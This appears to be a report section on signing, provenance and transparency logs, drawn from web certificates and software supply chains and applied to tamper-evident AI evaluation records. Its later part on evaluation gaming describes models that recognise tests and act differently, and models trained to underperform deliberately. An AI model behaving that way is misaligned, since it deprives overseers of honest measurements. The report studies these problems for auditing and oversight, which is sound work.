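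The system also needed people to check the logs, and site owners had a reason to do so. Google knew which certificates it had ordered for google.com, so it could recognise one it hadn't ordered. But even a capable owner can fail to check. Cloudflare runs public logs and a monitoring service for its customers, yet it admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it overlooked twelve unauthorised certificates for one of its own addresses, which millions of devices use to look up websites. An authority called Fina issued the first in February 2024, and Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

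Cloudflare's system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review, and Cloudflare had left it switched off for some domains. Staff misjudged the first two outside reports of the problem. Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that uses this address does not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out.

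Certificate Transparency also required little effort from website owners. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a less successful tool that let a site limit which keys browsers would accept for it. Few sites used it, many of those made mistakes, and a site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors. Chrome eventually removed the feature. With public logs, a small number of authorities handle most of the work, and site owners don't have to change their servers.

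### One software release, step by step

A software package passes through more hands than a certificate. Suppose the auditor's grader uses a free library, whose maintainers publish a new version on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. With the current tools, the release goes as follows:

1. The maintainers approve the source code on GitHub, a site for storing and building software, and start an automatic build on its machines.
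2. GitHub gives the build a short-lived token naming the project, the branch and the file of build instructions.
3. The build creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the key to the names in the token and expires after ten minutes.
4. The build writes a statement in a standard format called in-toto. The *subject* of the statement is the package's name and hash, and the *predicate* is a claim about the subject. Here, the claim says which source code, build service and settings produced the package.
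5. The build signs the statement and discards the private key. Sigstore records the signature and the time in a public log.
6. The user's software hashes the downloaded package, compares the result with the statement, and checks the signature. It also confirms that the log entry falls within the certificate's ten minutes and that the statement names the project the user expected.

A thief who copies a short-lived key the next day cannot use it, because the log would date any new signature after the certificate had expired. This also offers some protection if the elliptic curves that Sigstore commonly uses, which came under suspicion in December 2026, turn out to be broken. Someone who calculated an old private key would still need a log entry with an old date. However, the log signs its dates too, so the protection could depend on people having kept copies of the log.

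Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification that grades how far users can rely on such a statement. Level 1 requires only that the statement exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing keys. Users have to trust each developer at Level 2, but only the build platform at Level 3 (SLSA, 2026).

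If the build is reproducible, as enclave software should be, an outsider can also rebuild the package and compare hashes without trusting the original build service.

| Attack | What stops it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the package on a download server | Any valid signature on its hash | Changes made before signing |
| A thief copies a maintainer's permanent signing key | Ten-minute keys | A thief who controls the build while it runs |
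| A thief uploads malware with a stolen password | Provenance, if users insist on it | Malware sent to users who don't check |
| An impostor publishes a package that users mistake for the real one | Level 2 provenance, which names the true source | Malware from the true source |
| One build plants malware in another | Level 3 isolation | Malware in the approved source code |
| The build machine adds malware | An independent rebuild | Malware in the approved source code |
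| Someone secretly signs in the maintainers' name | A public log | Signatures that the maintainers never look up |

### How many packages have valid signatures

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured the use of older signing methods. Nearly everything on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, was signed. On PyPI, the main Python registry, signing declined after the registry gave it less emphasis. Many signatures failed the researchers' checks, for example because the key had expired or could not be found. The share that passed was 68.5 percent on Maven Central, 50.2 percent on PyPI and 20.2 percent on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Docker Hub, which has its own signing tools, was the only registry where every signature passed.

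In one study, registry rules affected how often people signed software, while news of major attacks and new standards had no measurable effect. The study compared existing registries rather than randomly chosen groups, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But the finding fits the history of web certificates, where browsers had to require logging.

Newer methods have spread quickly where registries support them. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm introduced Sigstore signatures in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024. Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance on 51.4 percent of popular npm packages and 25.9 percent of randomly drawn ones. The second figure probably overstates how common provenance is on npm as a whole, because the samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. By contrast, only 5.9 percent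 of the sampled releases on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and 0.1 percent on Maven Central had a Sigstore signature.

Users also have to act on these records. In November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, added an optional rule that rejects any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages with the rule switched on, and 16 failed. Version 6.3.1 of the package semver caused 14 of the failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, but pnpm reported it as a possible takeover. Among 4,516 public projects that use the rule, 994 had made an exception for that version.

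Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed twelve attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule would have caught 17 of them. It would have missed the other 24 because those packages had no earlier provenance to compare with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence. For 13, provenance from the attacker's own project would have been enough, because the rule checks whether provenance exists, not whether it names the right project. For the other two, the attacker would have had to replace the package's approved publishing channel, which the stolen account made possible. Refusing to install any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, because people usually found and removed the malware within hours.

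Auditors would face the same ambiguity, because a signature or log entry can be missing either because someone cheated or because an employee was in a hurry. Santos-Grueiro recommends that registries let each project declare in advance how it will publish its releases. An auditor and a developer could likewise announce before a test which records a valid result must have, so that neither could later dismiss a missing record as routine.

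### Malware with valid records

The worst failures happened when attackers got inside the process that produces genuine signatures. One example is xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan won the trust of its maintainer and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with genuine signatures and a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner control of other people's servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should.

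Better provenance would have made this attack harder but probably would not have stopped it. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code among test files in the public source, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. If users had insisted on a package built directly from the public source, Jia Tan would have had to publish the script there, where others might have read it. A reproducible build from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

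In an attack on TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries, the attacker needed no position of trust. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes on 11 May 2026. SLSA describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project. A badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges.
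2. The code planted malware in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. When the real release build loaded the cache, the malware copied the build's token from memory. It used the token to get a certificate from Sigstore and publish the packages.

The signed statements correctly named TanStack's project, branch and build instructions, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the malware. Several reports said that the packages had Level 3 provenance. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the build's access to the signing identity. The rules SLSA cites do prohibit what happened, although it has a reputation to defend. A valid signature does not guarantee that the build service met Level 3, so users have to check that separately.

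Both build runs that published the malware officially failed, because the malware broke the project's tests. An alert for releases from failed builds would have exposed the attack almost at once. Instead, outsiders noticed it within about 20 minutes, and TanStack learned of it from them.

Three weeks later, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published malware in at least 32 of Red Hat's packages, again with valid provenance. Build isolation could not have prevented this, because the attacker put the malware in the source code and bypassed review. A newer part of SLSA records whether a project reviewed each change. Users who required that record could have rejected these packages.

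Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had sent through the projects' own approved publishing channels. The pnpm rule would have flagged none of them.

Provenance can show who built a package, from what source and on which machine, but not whether the package is safe. Evaluation records have the same limit, and they also depend on the software that auditors install. If the grader in the running example had used a malicious library, the malware could have changed some of the 37 harmful verdicts before the auditor hashed anything, and every later hash and signature would still have been valid. An auditor should therefore fix the exact version and hash of every library well before the test, and avoid releases only hours old.

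### Signing models and listing their ingredients

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop it. A large model can fill dozens of files, so the tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the list once. It can sign with Sigstore or an ordinary key. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a missing or altered file. Nvidia uses the tool to sign the models it publishes in its catalogue.

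A signature of this kind shows who published a model but not what the model does. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) mentions about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when users loaded them. Their uploaders could have signed them too. For Llama 4 Maverick, a signature would have confirmed that the downloaded files came from Meta, but not that Chatbot Arena had ranked a different version. The evaluation record would have to include the hash of the tested model to show that.

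An AI bill of materials goes further back and lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, software and training settings. Developers usually write such documentation by hand, and readers have to take it on trust. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that produces the list automatically while it trains the model:

1. The developer uploads the dataset, the starting model and the settings.
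2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software and hardware it used.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and links them in a signed in-toto record.
4. It signs the finished list, which anyone can check with the platform's public key.

In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded, with negligible extra computation. Developers cannot run their own code on it and must use approved procedures, which for now cover only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) with the TensorFlow software library. Vandendriessche and colleagues impose this limit because a developer's code could interfere with the records, as the malware in TanStack's build did.

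A company training a leading language model is unlikely to accept these limits. The design seems better suited to evaluations, where a fixed procedure is an advantage. An auditor could upload the prompts and grader to a neutral platform that allows no later changes and signs a record of every run. But if the model was trained elsewhere, the platform could not tell whether the training data included the test questions.

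### Why nobody can rebuild a model to check it

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that outsiders cannot check an AI model by rebuilding it, because two training runs with the same data, code and machines produce different weights. The same rounding differences that can change a model's replies build up over millions of training steps.

Suppose an attacker takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor in a model. The cluster signs a valid statement about how it made the weights. An investigator then repeats the training on clean machines and gets a different hash. With software, this comparison would have exposed the attack, but here the mismatch doesn't prove anything, because the hashes would have differed even if the model had no backdoor.

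Engineers can force training operations into a fixed order, as LLM-42 does for replies, and small training runs can then give identical weights on identical hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate the point when they call training inherently impossible to repeat. For the largest models, the bigger obstacle is that repeating the training would cost about as much as doing it the first time, so few outsiders could afford the check even if it worked perfectly.

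Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work into parts. Preparing the data, converting file formats and compressing the weights can give identical results each time, so outsiders can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step would then depend on signed statements. Secure enclaves could make those statements more trustworthy, and investigators could check whether a repeated run gives statistically similar weights. They say neither method is yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

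This is a smaller problem for an audit than for a full history of the model. The hash of the weights identifies the model that the auditor tested, regardless of how the developer made it. But the hash cannot rule out a hidden backdoor that the auditor's prompts never triggered.

### A build record and an evaluation record compared

| | Build record | Evaluation record |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Source code, libraries and build settings | Weights, system prompt, sampling settings, test prompts and grader |
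| Result | A file that users install | A score that readers have to interpret |
| Link to the user | Users can hash the file they receive | Users of a closed model receive only its replies |
| Who signs | The build service | The host signs the replies, and the auditor signs the scores |
| Repeating the work | Gives an identical file if the build is reproducible | Usually gives slightly different replies and a similar score |
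| Unrecorded work | Users can refuse to install the file | Whoever ran a secret test still knows the score |
| Who can spot a false entry | The maintainers, who know what they released | The developer and the auditor, who know which tests they ran |
| Most likely cheat | An outsider | The developer, the auditor or the host |

Evaluations are easier to check by repetition than training runs are. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model twice, but a party with the weights can recheck 1,000 replies with little compute, using a method such as Token-DiFR.

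The last row of the table shows the most important difference. A package's maintainers and users nearly always both want to keep outsiders from tampering with it. In an evaluation, the people who create the record may themselves want to mislead readers. Web certificates are therefore a closer precedent than software packages. Certificate authorities create the entries, but anyone can check the logs for changes, browsers can reject certificates that break the rules, and site owners have a reason to look for mistakes.

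An evaluation log could copy much of this. Regulators or large customers could refuse to consider unlogged scores, and a developer could check the log for entries about tests that never took place. Few readers would check 1,000 transcripts themselves. SLSA addresses the same problem in software by having a trusted verifier check all the statements and publish one signed summary.

Missing runs are harder to deal with. A developer who secretly tests ten versions of a model learns which one to submit even if the tests are never logged, whereas an unlogged certificate is useless to its owner if browsers reject it. Site owners search the log for certificates that should not exist, but readers of an evaluation log would need to find runs that nobody entered. If the developer and the auditor both prefer to hide a bad run, neither will report it. An independent host could help by publishing the number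 of requests it processed for the audit, which readers could compare with the number of transcripts in the log.

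## Surveys of evaluation reports, and how transcripts can be signed

A host's count of requests helps only if readers have transcripts to compare it with. Most published results omit even the basic test settings, although evaluators often hold much fuller records.

### What published results leave out

In the largest survey so far, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract, 101,955 in the body) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. They first reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run or use evaluations to decide what a good report should contain. They then took results from a shared database and matched up the model names, since one source may write "gpt-4" where another writes "OpenAI GPT-4". Finally, they used software to check each record for missing fields.

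The strictest check covered the minimum another tester would need to repeat a test, across 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule.

| Field | Share of records without it |
|---|---|
| Maximum length of a reply | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits (tests of agents only) | 100% |
| At least one required field | 96.5% |

On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6 percent of the basic fields on average and the developers filled in none. No record linked to a plan that the evaluator had registered in advance.

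Even the few records that passed would not satisfy a skeptic, because the check does not cover the random seed or the hardware and does not require any hashes. However, the developer may have published a field that is missing from the database, for example in a footnote that nobody copied.

This matters more for another of the survey's main figures, that the median benchmark has only 10.7 percent of 28 documentation fields, or about three. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, automatically generated by a separate tool. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description had 93 percent of the fields and the others had 11 percent. The low median therefore mostly reflects the two thirds of benchmarks that had no description in the database, and is weak evidence of how well their creators documented them.

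Readers can seldom compare two reports of the same test, because 98.2 percent of the pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had scored the same model by the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the survey's 5 percent threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, but some gaps are far too large to be explained by it. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

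On another benchmark, one organisation reported 20.9 percent for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 and 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one. The survey could also have confused some tests, since its name-matching was right for only 77.4 percent of a sample of benchmark names. Hashes of the weights and the questions would show whether the model and the test were the same.

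Developers also change their evaluation procedures from one model to the next. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten trials on GPQA, a science test. On AIME, a mathematics contest, OpenAI scored o1 by majority vote over 64 answers and o3 by majority vote over eight.

### What logs and badges record

Many evaluators run their tests with Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log contains the model's name, the settings, the software package versions, the times, and every prompt, reply and score. It also contains the hash that identifies the test code's commit, and a flag for uncommitted changes. If the flag is on, the hash does not identify the code that ran.

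According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw API traffic only for the first few calls to each model and for errors. An auditor who expects a dispute should turn on full logging, because the raw traffic records exactly what the server returned.

Inspect also lets evaluators correct a score after the test. If they use its editing function, the log keeps the old value, the time, the reason and the editor's name. In the running example, the log would show that an auditor had used this function to reclassify 20 harmful replies as technical errors. But editors type in the name themselves, and anyone who can write to the file can edit the file in another program without leaving a record. The log's main fields include no signature or hash of its contents. The format works well for honest colleagues, but it was not designed to convince someone who suspects the evaluator.

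Two websites mark some results as "verified", but they mean different things by it. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a feature, still in development, that marks a result as verified if it has a valid cryptographic token. The token shows that the evaluation ran with Inspect on Hugging Face's job service, but the hash of the dataset's version is optional, so two verified scores may be based on different questions.

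The check mark on the Evaluation Cards website shows only that the data came through the organisation's own account, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*. A developer who invented a score and submitted it from that account would also get the mark. The EvalEval Coalition also points out that a model's owner can hide results on the model's Hugging Face page, so the scores shown there may be incomplete.

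### A manifest for the running example

An auditor could add the missing protection with a manifest, a short file that lists every part of an evaluation with its hash. For the audit of 1,000 prompts, it could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | Run 1 of 1 planned, with the number of the log entry that announced it |
| Model | The name used in the API, and the developer's commitment to the weights |
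| System prompt | Salted hash |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 400 tokens per reply, seed 48213 |
| Test prompts | Root of a Merkle tree of 1,000 salted hashes |
| Tool code | Hash of the code and of the list of library versions |
| Grader | Hash of the program, or the grading model's name, settings and instructions |
| Transcripts | Number (1,000), final value of the hash chain, root of the Merkle tree |
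| Result | 37 harmful, none excluded, 3.7% |
| Time | Start and end of the run |
| Signatures | Auditor and developer |

The parties have to agree on exactly how the file is written, character by character. One program may write a temperature as 1.0 and another as 1, and the hashes will differ even though nobody cheated. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes rules that could also be used for an evaluation manifest. They fix the order of the fields, the spacing, the text encoding and the format of numbers. They also reject any file in which a field appears twice, because programs differ in which copy they use.

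The manifest uses two structures for the transcripts because they do different jobs. The Merkle tree, which the auditor builds at the end, makes it possible to open one transcript without the others. The chain grows during the test:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the salted hash of transcript i, and c₀ is a string of zeros. KNOX records an agent's actions in a similar chain. Testing programs usually send several prompts at once, so the auditor should number the transcripts in the order the replies arrive.

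### Editing or dropping a transcript

A toy hash that readers can compute by hand shows how the chain's values depend on the transcripts. The chain starts at 0. At each step, the hash multiplies the previous value by 7, adds a number that stands for the transcript, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

| Record | Transcripts | Chain values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 30, 5, 44 | 12, 13, 96, **9** |
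| Second transcript edited | 12, 31, 5, 44 | 12, 14, 2, **58** |
| Second transcript dropped | 12, 5, 44 | 12, 89, **61** |
| Second and third swapped | 12, 5, 30, 44 | 12, 89, 47, **70** |

If the auditor signed the value 9, none of the altered records matches the signature. A forger could easily repair the toy chain by also changing the last number from 44 to 96, which brings the final value back to 9. With a secure hash such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a text that restores the final value.

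*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives the proof. If two different lists ended in the same chain value, tracing the chain backwards would lead to a step where two different inputs gave the same hash, which would break the hash function. The argument has a small gap when the lists differ in length, and signing the number of transcripts closes it.

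If someone edits transcript 412 in the real audit after the auditor has signed, the transcript's hash changes, along with the 589 chain values from the 412th to the last and the root of the tree. If someone drops the transcript, the number of transcripts also falls to 999. The auditor can publish the list of 1,000 salted hashes so that readers can find which transcript no longer matches. The list is only 32 kilobytes and reveals no text.

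None of this stops an auditor from editing the transcripts before signing them. The auditor can limit the opportunity by posting the chain's current value to a transparency log after every 100 replies. An auditor who finds the final rate inconvenient then can't rewrite the first 900 transcripts without contradicting the log. But an auditor who planned to cheat could invent replies from the beginning, and the chain would still be consistent.

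### Who has to sign

The auditor's signature shows only that the auditor stands by the text. The developer's signature on each reply rules out invented replies and false denials, but the auditor can still leave out transcripts. Two signatures and a shared count remove most of the remaining room for either side to cheat alone:

1. The auditor sends a prompt with its number and a signature.
2. The developer's server returns the reply and signs the hashes of the prompt and the reply together with the number, the model's name, the settings and the server's software version.
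3. The auditor checks the signature before accepting the reply, and records any unsigned reply as a failure.
4. After every 100 replies, both sides calculate the chain value and sign it.
5. At the end, both sign the manifest, which gives the total number of transcripts.

The auditor can't drop 20 harmful transcripts after step 4, because the developer has signed a chain that contains them. The developer also can't claim later that the auditor sent only easy prompts. However, the auditor and developer can still agree to discard a whole run, and the developer can still sign the wrong model name.

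Signatures take up little storage, even with ML-DSA, whose signatures are much longer than those of older schemes. At the middle of ML-DSA's three security levels, each is about 3.3 kilobytes, so a thousand take up about 3.3 megabytes.

A developer's signature protects only the parts of a transcript that it covers. Chueayen's proposed receipt covers a hash of the request, the model's name, the time and an outcome such as "allowed" or "blocked", but not the reply. A regulator could use such a receipt to confirm that the developer let a prompt through to the model, but the auditor could attach any reply to it. Chueayen also states that the receipt does not establish when the issuer signed it, whether the named model ran, or whether the issuer left out other decisions. To find omissions, the draft suggests comparing the receipts with records that the issuer did not produce. In an audit, the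 auditor's own chain is such a record.

### If the developer will not sign

A saved copy of an encrypted web session doesn't prove what the server sent, because the server signs only the opening of the session. After that, both sides encrypt and check messages with the same secret keys, so the auditor could have written the server's half of the conversation.

Proofs of web sessions, the best known of which is the open-source project TLSNotary, get around this by splitting the auditor's keys between the auditor and an outside notary, so that neither can forge a server's message alone. The auditor commits to the traffic, and the notary signs the commitment without seeing the text. The auditor can later reveal selected parts. The developer does not have to agree or change its servers, so this is the only option when a company won't cooperate. However, the auditor and the notary could collude,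 the extra computation slows each session, and the proof identifies the website that sent the reply but not the model that produced it.

A record signed by an enclave can include more about the model. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci proposes that an enclave sign one record for each grant application that an AI model scores. The record links the model and scoring rules to the output and to two hashes of the application, one of the submitted file and one of the cleaned text that the model read. An AI audit would benefit from the same two hashes. A server often changes a prompt before the model sees it, for instance by adding standing instructions, and a faulty template can damage it, as vLLM's did with Kimi K2. Nobody could detect these changes from a record that contained only the hash of what the auditor sent.

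| Method | Who has to cooperate | What it proves about a reply | Main weakness | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-signed replies | Developer | The developer sent it | The developer can name the wrong model | No large developer is known to |
| Web-session proof | A notary | The developer's website sent it | The auditor and notary can collude | Independent projects; works without the developer's help |
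| Enclave-signed output | Host, and the developer if the weights are secret | Software with a known hash produced it | Physical attacks, and secret or faulty software | Microsoft Azure and specialist hosts run models in enclaves |

Many enclave services prove to a customer that the connection ends inside an approved enclave. This proof convinces an auditor who is testing a model in the enclave, but the auditor can't pass it on to a regulator unless the enclave also signs each prompt and reply. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, which is not itself a service that auditors can use.

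When a developer has agreed to an audit, co-signing is the sensible minimum because it needs only ordinary software. It can be combined with recomputing a sample of replies to test which model wrote them, which the signature cannot show.

### Showing one transcript and withholding the rest

Evaluators disagree on how much to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that they should be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge their work and, where feasible, repeat it. According to UK AISI's summary, the piece also supports "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold material such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards and details of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

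With a signed tree, an auditor can withhold such material but cannot change it later. To reveal only transcript 412 to a regulator, the auditor provides the transcript's text and salt, the signed manifest and a ten-hash inclusion proof.

The auditor can also hash the prompt, the reply and the verdict of each transcript separately, each with its own salt, before combining the three hashes. The public can then see all 1,000 verdicts and count the 37 harmful ones without seeing any of the text. To check the verdicts, the regulator picks transcripts at random after the auditor has signed the root. If the auditor had marked 20 harmful replies as harmless, a random sample of 100 from the 963 marked harmless would include at least one of them about 89 percent of the time.

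Chueayen says that companies should treat unsalted hashes of requests as potentially personal data, since outsiders can guess short requests. Secret salts prevent this and make deletion possible. If an auditor has to erase private data in a transcript, they can destroy the text and the salt and keep the hash. The hash then reveals nothing, and people can still verify the rest of the tree, but nobody can examine that transcript again.

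The size of a record can also reveal something about its contents. Kao notes that a large entry in a medical log may indicate an image or a long clinical note. In a safety test, refusals are usually short and harmful answers long, so someone who saw only the sizes of the encrypted transcripts could estimate the score. Kao solves this by making every public entry the same size, as the entries in a list of hashes already are.

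### Keys and records over the years

Losing a private key does little harm to old records, since anyone can still check them with the public key. Theft is much worse because a thief can backdate forgeries, and Chueayen acknowledges that the proposed receipts alone cannot distinguish these from real records. The receipts also use Ed25519, a signature scheme whose security is now in doubt. The format's version number would allow a later draft to replace Ed25519.

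An auditor and a developer can limit these risks by each creating a new key for every audit. Each should sign the new key's public half with their organisation's main key, log that public half before the test, and destroy the private half after signing the manifest, so that a thief who breaks in later can't steal it. They should also have the signed manifest timestamped, and timestamp it again with a newer method before the old one becomes unsafe. Outsiders should keep copies of the public keys, because a company can close or take down its website.

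The salts and transcripts need as much care as the keys. If the auditor loses them, the manifest still proves that 1,000 transcripts existed, but nobody can open any of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggests that contracts set rules for storing, deleting or escrowing the evaluators' notes. It also warns that too much developer control over the records could make an assessment less independent or less credible. Escrow with a third party would protect the transcripts if either the developer or the auditor wanted to get rid of them.

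### Standards and proposals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The group's design is general enough for an evaluation manifest. An issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its published rules, such as who may submit, but does not check that the statement is true. It then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can confirm that the statement is in the log.

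Chueayen's draft, by contrast, is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Individual drafts expire after six months unless the author renews them, and this one expires on 9 February 2027. It also uses the word "receipt" to mean the issuer's own signed claim. A SCITT receipt comes from the log, so it adds a second party's evidence that the statement existed.

Chueayen lists three related drafts, also by individuals. Two cover signed records of what AI agents did and of decisions about access between machines. The third, by Tsyrulnikov, is closer to what an auditor needs because it would combine the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and an enclave's report in one signed record.

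SCITT does not specify which fields an evaluation record must contain. Evaluators would have to agree on these, and they already have groups where they can do so. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) records that the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, in December 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). A short list of required hashes and signatures in either document would give developers a common format to support, so each auditor would not have to negotiate one.

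## Evidence on whether records deter gaming

A common format would make evaluation records easier to produce and check, but whether it would make anyone more honest depends on what people stand to gain and lose by cheating.

### When cheating stops paying

Let G be what a developer or auditor gains by gaming an evaluation, p the chance of detection, and F the penalty that follows. Gaming is a bad bet when

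p × F > G

If cheating brings a gain of 10 and the penalty is 50, in the same unit, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/50, or 20 percent, to deter it. At 10 percent, the expected penalty is only 5, so a cheat still expects a net gain of 5, but at 30 percent the expected penalty rises to 15, which is more than the gain. The threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17 percent, if a cheat who is caught also loses the gain, for example because a regulator halts the release.

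The value of p depends on more than whether a signed record exists. Somebody has to check the record, the check has to reveal the gaming, and somebody has to act on it. If the chances of these three are 50, 90 and 40 percent, a cheat is penalized only 18 percent of the time, and gaming is still worthwhile. If nobody checks, p is zero, and neither stronger cryptography nor a larger penalty makes any difference. In the running example, an auditor who drops 20 harmful transcripts from a signed chain of 1,000 leaves an obvious mismatch, but faces no penalty if nobody compares the totals.

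The formula describes people who weigh the risk of being caught. Records can also help find honest mistakes, such as the faults in vLLM that spoiled Kimi K2's tool calls, but the threat of a penalty would not have prevented those faults.

### What records can expose

| Kind of gaming | Do records raise the chance of detection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | Yes | Recomputation or an enclave's report can show that other weights produced the replies |
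| Editing prompts after the test | Yes | The edited prompts don't match the timestamped hash |
| Dropping runs | Yes, if the rules require a log entry before each run | The log shows a run without a result |
| Inventing transcripts | Yes, if the developer signs each reply | The invented replies have no valid signature |
| Training towards the test | No | A hash fixes the weights but not what shaped them |
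| Choosing easy tests | No | An easy test can have a perfect record |
| Weak elicitation | Very little | The record shows the settings, but not what a more determined tester would have found |
| A model that recognises tests | No | The same weights produce both kinds of behaviour |
| Collusion between developer and auditor | Not by themselves | Both parties sign the same false record |

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or several attempts. An auditor who allows one attempt and no tools on a test of dangerous abilities can truthfully report a low score. A committed plan would show that the auditor chose these limits in advance, but not that they were reasonable.

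Drawing fresh prompts after the developer has committed to a model helps against training towards the test. It reduces the gain from such training but does not change the chance of detection.

Better records could also lead developers to switch to forms of cheating that the records are less likely to expose. Suppose a developer can gain 10 by swapping the model or 6 by steering the auditor towards easy tests. If records raise the chance of detecting a swap to 50 percent and the penalty is 50, a swap now has an expected result of −15. Steering the auditor still gains 6, so a developer who is willing to cheat will do that instead. Scores would then be only somewhat less inflated, even though the records would be flawless.

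Models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem, and it may arise without anyone intending it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports increased signs that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that showed this awareness affects how models behave.

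A developer could also train a model to do badly on evaluations on purpose. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call making evaluations robust to this "a very difficult open problem". They propose sealing a second processor into the same tamper-proof case as each AI chip to check claims about how the chip is used. This processor could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but they expect this to be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets.

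### Volkswagen's test mode

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, some of these vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

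Volkswagen's laboratory readings were genuine, and its cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory, so a hash of the software would have matched in both places. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators discovered the cheat after independent analysis. By September 2015, when the EPA issued its first notice, Volkswagen had been selling these cars for several years.

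The threat of large penalties did not prevent this. Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, a total of about $7,300 per vehicle. It also reached separate multi-billion-dollar settlements. If the software had been worth, for illustration, $1,000 per car, a 14 percent chance of paying $7,300 should have been enough to deter it. Nobody outside the company knows what odds or penalty its managers expected, but the penalty could not have deterred them if they did not think they would be caught.

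A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its routine checks. An AI auditor could similarly compare a model's behaviour in the audit with its behaviour in ordinary use, for example by sending disguised test prompts through customer accounts. Signed transcripts from the audit would give this comparison a baseline that the developer could not later dispute.

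### What changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat

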